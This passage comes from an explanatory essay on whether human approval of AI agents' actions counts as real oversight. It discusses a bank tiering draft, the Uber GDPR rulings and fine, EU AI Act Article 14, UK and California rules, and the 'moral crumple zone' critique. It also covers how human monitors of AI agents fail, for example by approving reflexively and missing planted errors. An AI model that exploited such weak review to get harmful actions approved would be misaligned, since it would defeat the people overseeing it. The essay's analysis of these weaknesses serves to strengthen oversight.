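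To claim T2, a bank needs logs that show reviewers taking time, sometimes editing and sometimes rejecting. Switching on an approval screen isn't enough. If the logs show consistent reflexive approval, the agent counts as T3. The draft's other evidence is whether the screen displays an action's consequences, the quality of a sample of reviews, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. Even when an outside assessor does the testing, the evidence has to include approval logs from the bank's own use of the agent.

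The consequence is a good idea because it gives the bank a reason to care whether its reviewers are reading. But the indicators are not equally strong, and the planted errors should count most because the others can mislead. Ana's log could look fine, since she rejects as often as Tom and could take as long. A careful reviewer of an excellent agent might reject almost nothing and seem to be approving by reflex, and a reviewer with only two buttons can't edit.

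No US regulator seems likely to impose this scheme soon. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk.

### Uber's "purely symbolic" review

Courts and regulators have their own tests of whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. But according to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), EU guidelines require that person to have more than a symbolic role, and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

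On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. As BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains, Uber argued that software only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team made the final decision after considering other facts. The court found that Uber had not explained how these employees influenced the outcome, and saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers. It held that the decisions about those three were solely automated. Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible enough.

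WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples of the team speaking to a driver after a warning and then deciding whether to close the account.

A reviewer with only Approve and Reject could probably satisfy this test, since rejecting the software's recommendation would keep the driver's account open. But a log of button presses would not prove that the reviewer had met it. Uber already said that two people had decided each case, but it needed evidence that they had looked beyond the software's warning and sometimes overruled it. A rejection rate above zero would help, though it is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill.

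The court also ruled on related cases in which drivers for Uber and another ride company, Ola, requested information about systems that set fares, matched drivers with passengers and scored fraud risk. It read the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions as covering only solely automated ones. Austria's regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020. Metikoš criticises the court's reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. That reading means a driver who gets a meaningful human review loses the right to an explanation, which gives companies another reason to claim that their reviews are meaningful.

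A company can face a large fine if its decisions lack real human review. In August 2026, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) announced that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing accounts, temporarily or permanently, without any human intervention. CNIL, the French regulator, had passed on a complaint representing more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews.

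The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. The changes were still under negotiation in July 2026.

### A stop button and a second person

The EU's AI Act covers how companies design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Under Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

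- understand what it can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

These rules were postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

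Under Article 14, an agent probably needs more controls than Approve and Reject. Reject lets the reviewer disregard a proposal, but it may stop only one action while the agent carries on. It also can't reverse an action the reviewer has already approved. The system would need a way to stop the whole task and, where possible, to undo approved actions, though these controls could sit elsewhere on the screen.

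The clause on automation bias is easier to meet because the system must only enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias. A warning and some training might be enough, even if reviewers kept approving wrong proposals. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A strict regulator could take that to mean that reviewers must catch a decent share of wrong proposals, but the article doesn't specify how many.

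For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Two buttons could be enough here, because each person only has to confirm or reject the match. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, which removes the protection in some cases where a false match could do the most harm.

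### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which has been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

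The data protection regulator explains what this means in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on which consultation closed in May. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
- consider the relevant data

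The reviewer should assess every decision, and the organisation should record how they did it. Spot checks don't count as real review, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

Approve and Reject could meet these criteria for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a licence, but they fit less well when the decision is an amount. If software proposes a benefit of £300 a month and the official thinks £350 is right, rejecting the proposal may leave the claimant with nothing. Unless a rejection sends the case to someone who can set the amount, the official has only a veto, which may not be the discretion the guidance describes.

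The rule against spot checks also affects organisations that send only suspicious cases to a person. Decisions that software makes alone are still solely automated, however well people review the other cases. If those decisions have significant effects, the organisation must tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

California's privacy agency finalised rules in 2025 for software that substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. The main duties for existing systems are due to start in January 2027. Software falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output and other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules are separate from SB 1120, which reserves medical denials for licensed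 professionals.

The requirement to analyse other information is the hardest for a simple approval screen to meet. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary and two buttons would probably fail it, but could meet it if the screen also showed the full case file.

None of these four laws sets a minimum catch rate. Ana could have the authority, the training and the case file, spend three minutes on every decision, and still miss 86 of 100 harmful proposals.

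### Whether the reviewer just takes the blame

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

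An approval screen makes it easy to blame the clerk who reviews an AI's proposed actions. It records who approved each harmful action and when, even if the clerk had 18 seconds for a check that takes a minute. An Escalate button wouldn't necessarily help, since managers could then also blame the clerk for not using it.

The best reply is that the laws don't have to work this way, and in the Uber case they didn't. The court treated the Kraków team's weak review as Uber's failure, and the Dutch regulator fined the company. If reviewers lack the authority or information to change a decision, the company can't use their approval as a defence. Abolishing the review would also leave nobody to correct a mistake before a driver loses their account.

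The reply is only partly convincing. Those decisions protected the drivers, but they don't stop a company from disciplining its own reviewers, as Waymo does by withdrawing a remote agent's certification after a mistake. A company might also pass the legal tests with reviewers like Ana, then cite her training and authority when something goes wrong.

Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Seeded errors could provide that evidence and would also help decide who is responsible for a miss. If nine out of ten trained clerks catch a planted error with the same screen and the same amount of time, the one who misses it may need help or a different job. If nearly everyone misses it, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, punishing the person who pressed Approve would not fix the cause. The company should change the screen or the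 workload, or stop relying on that review.
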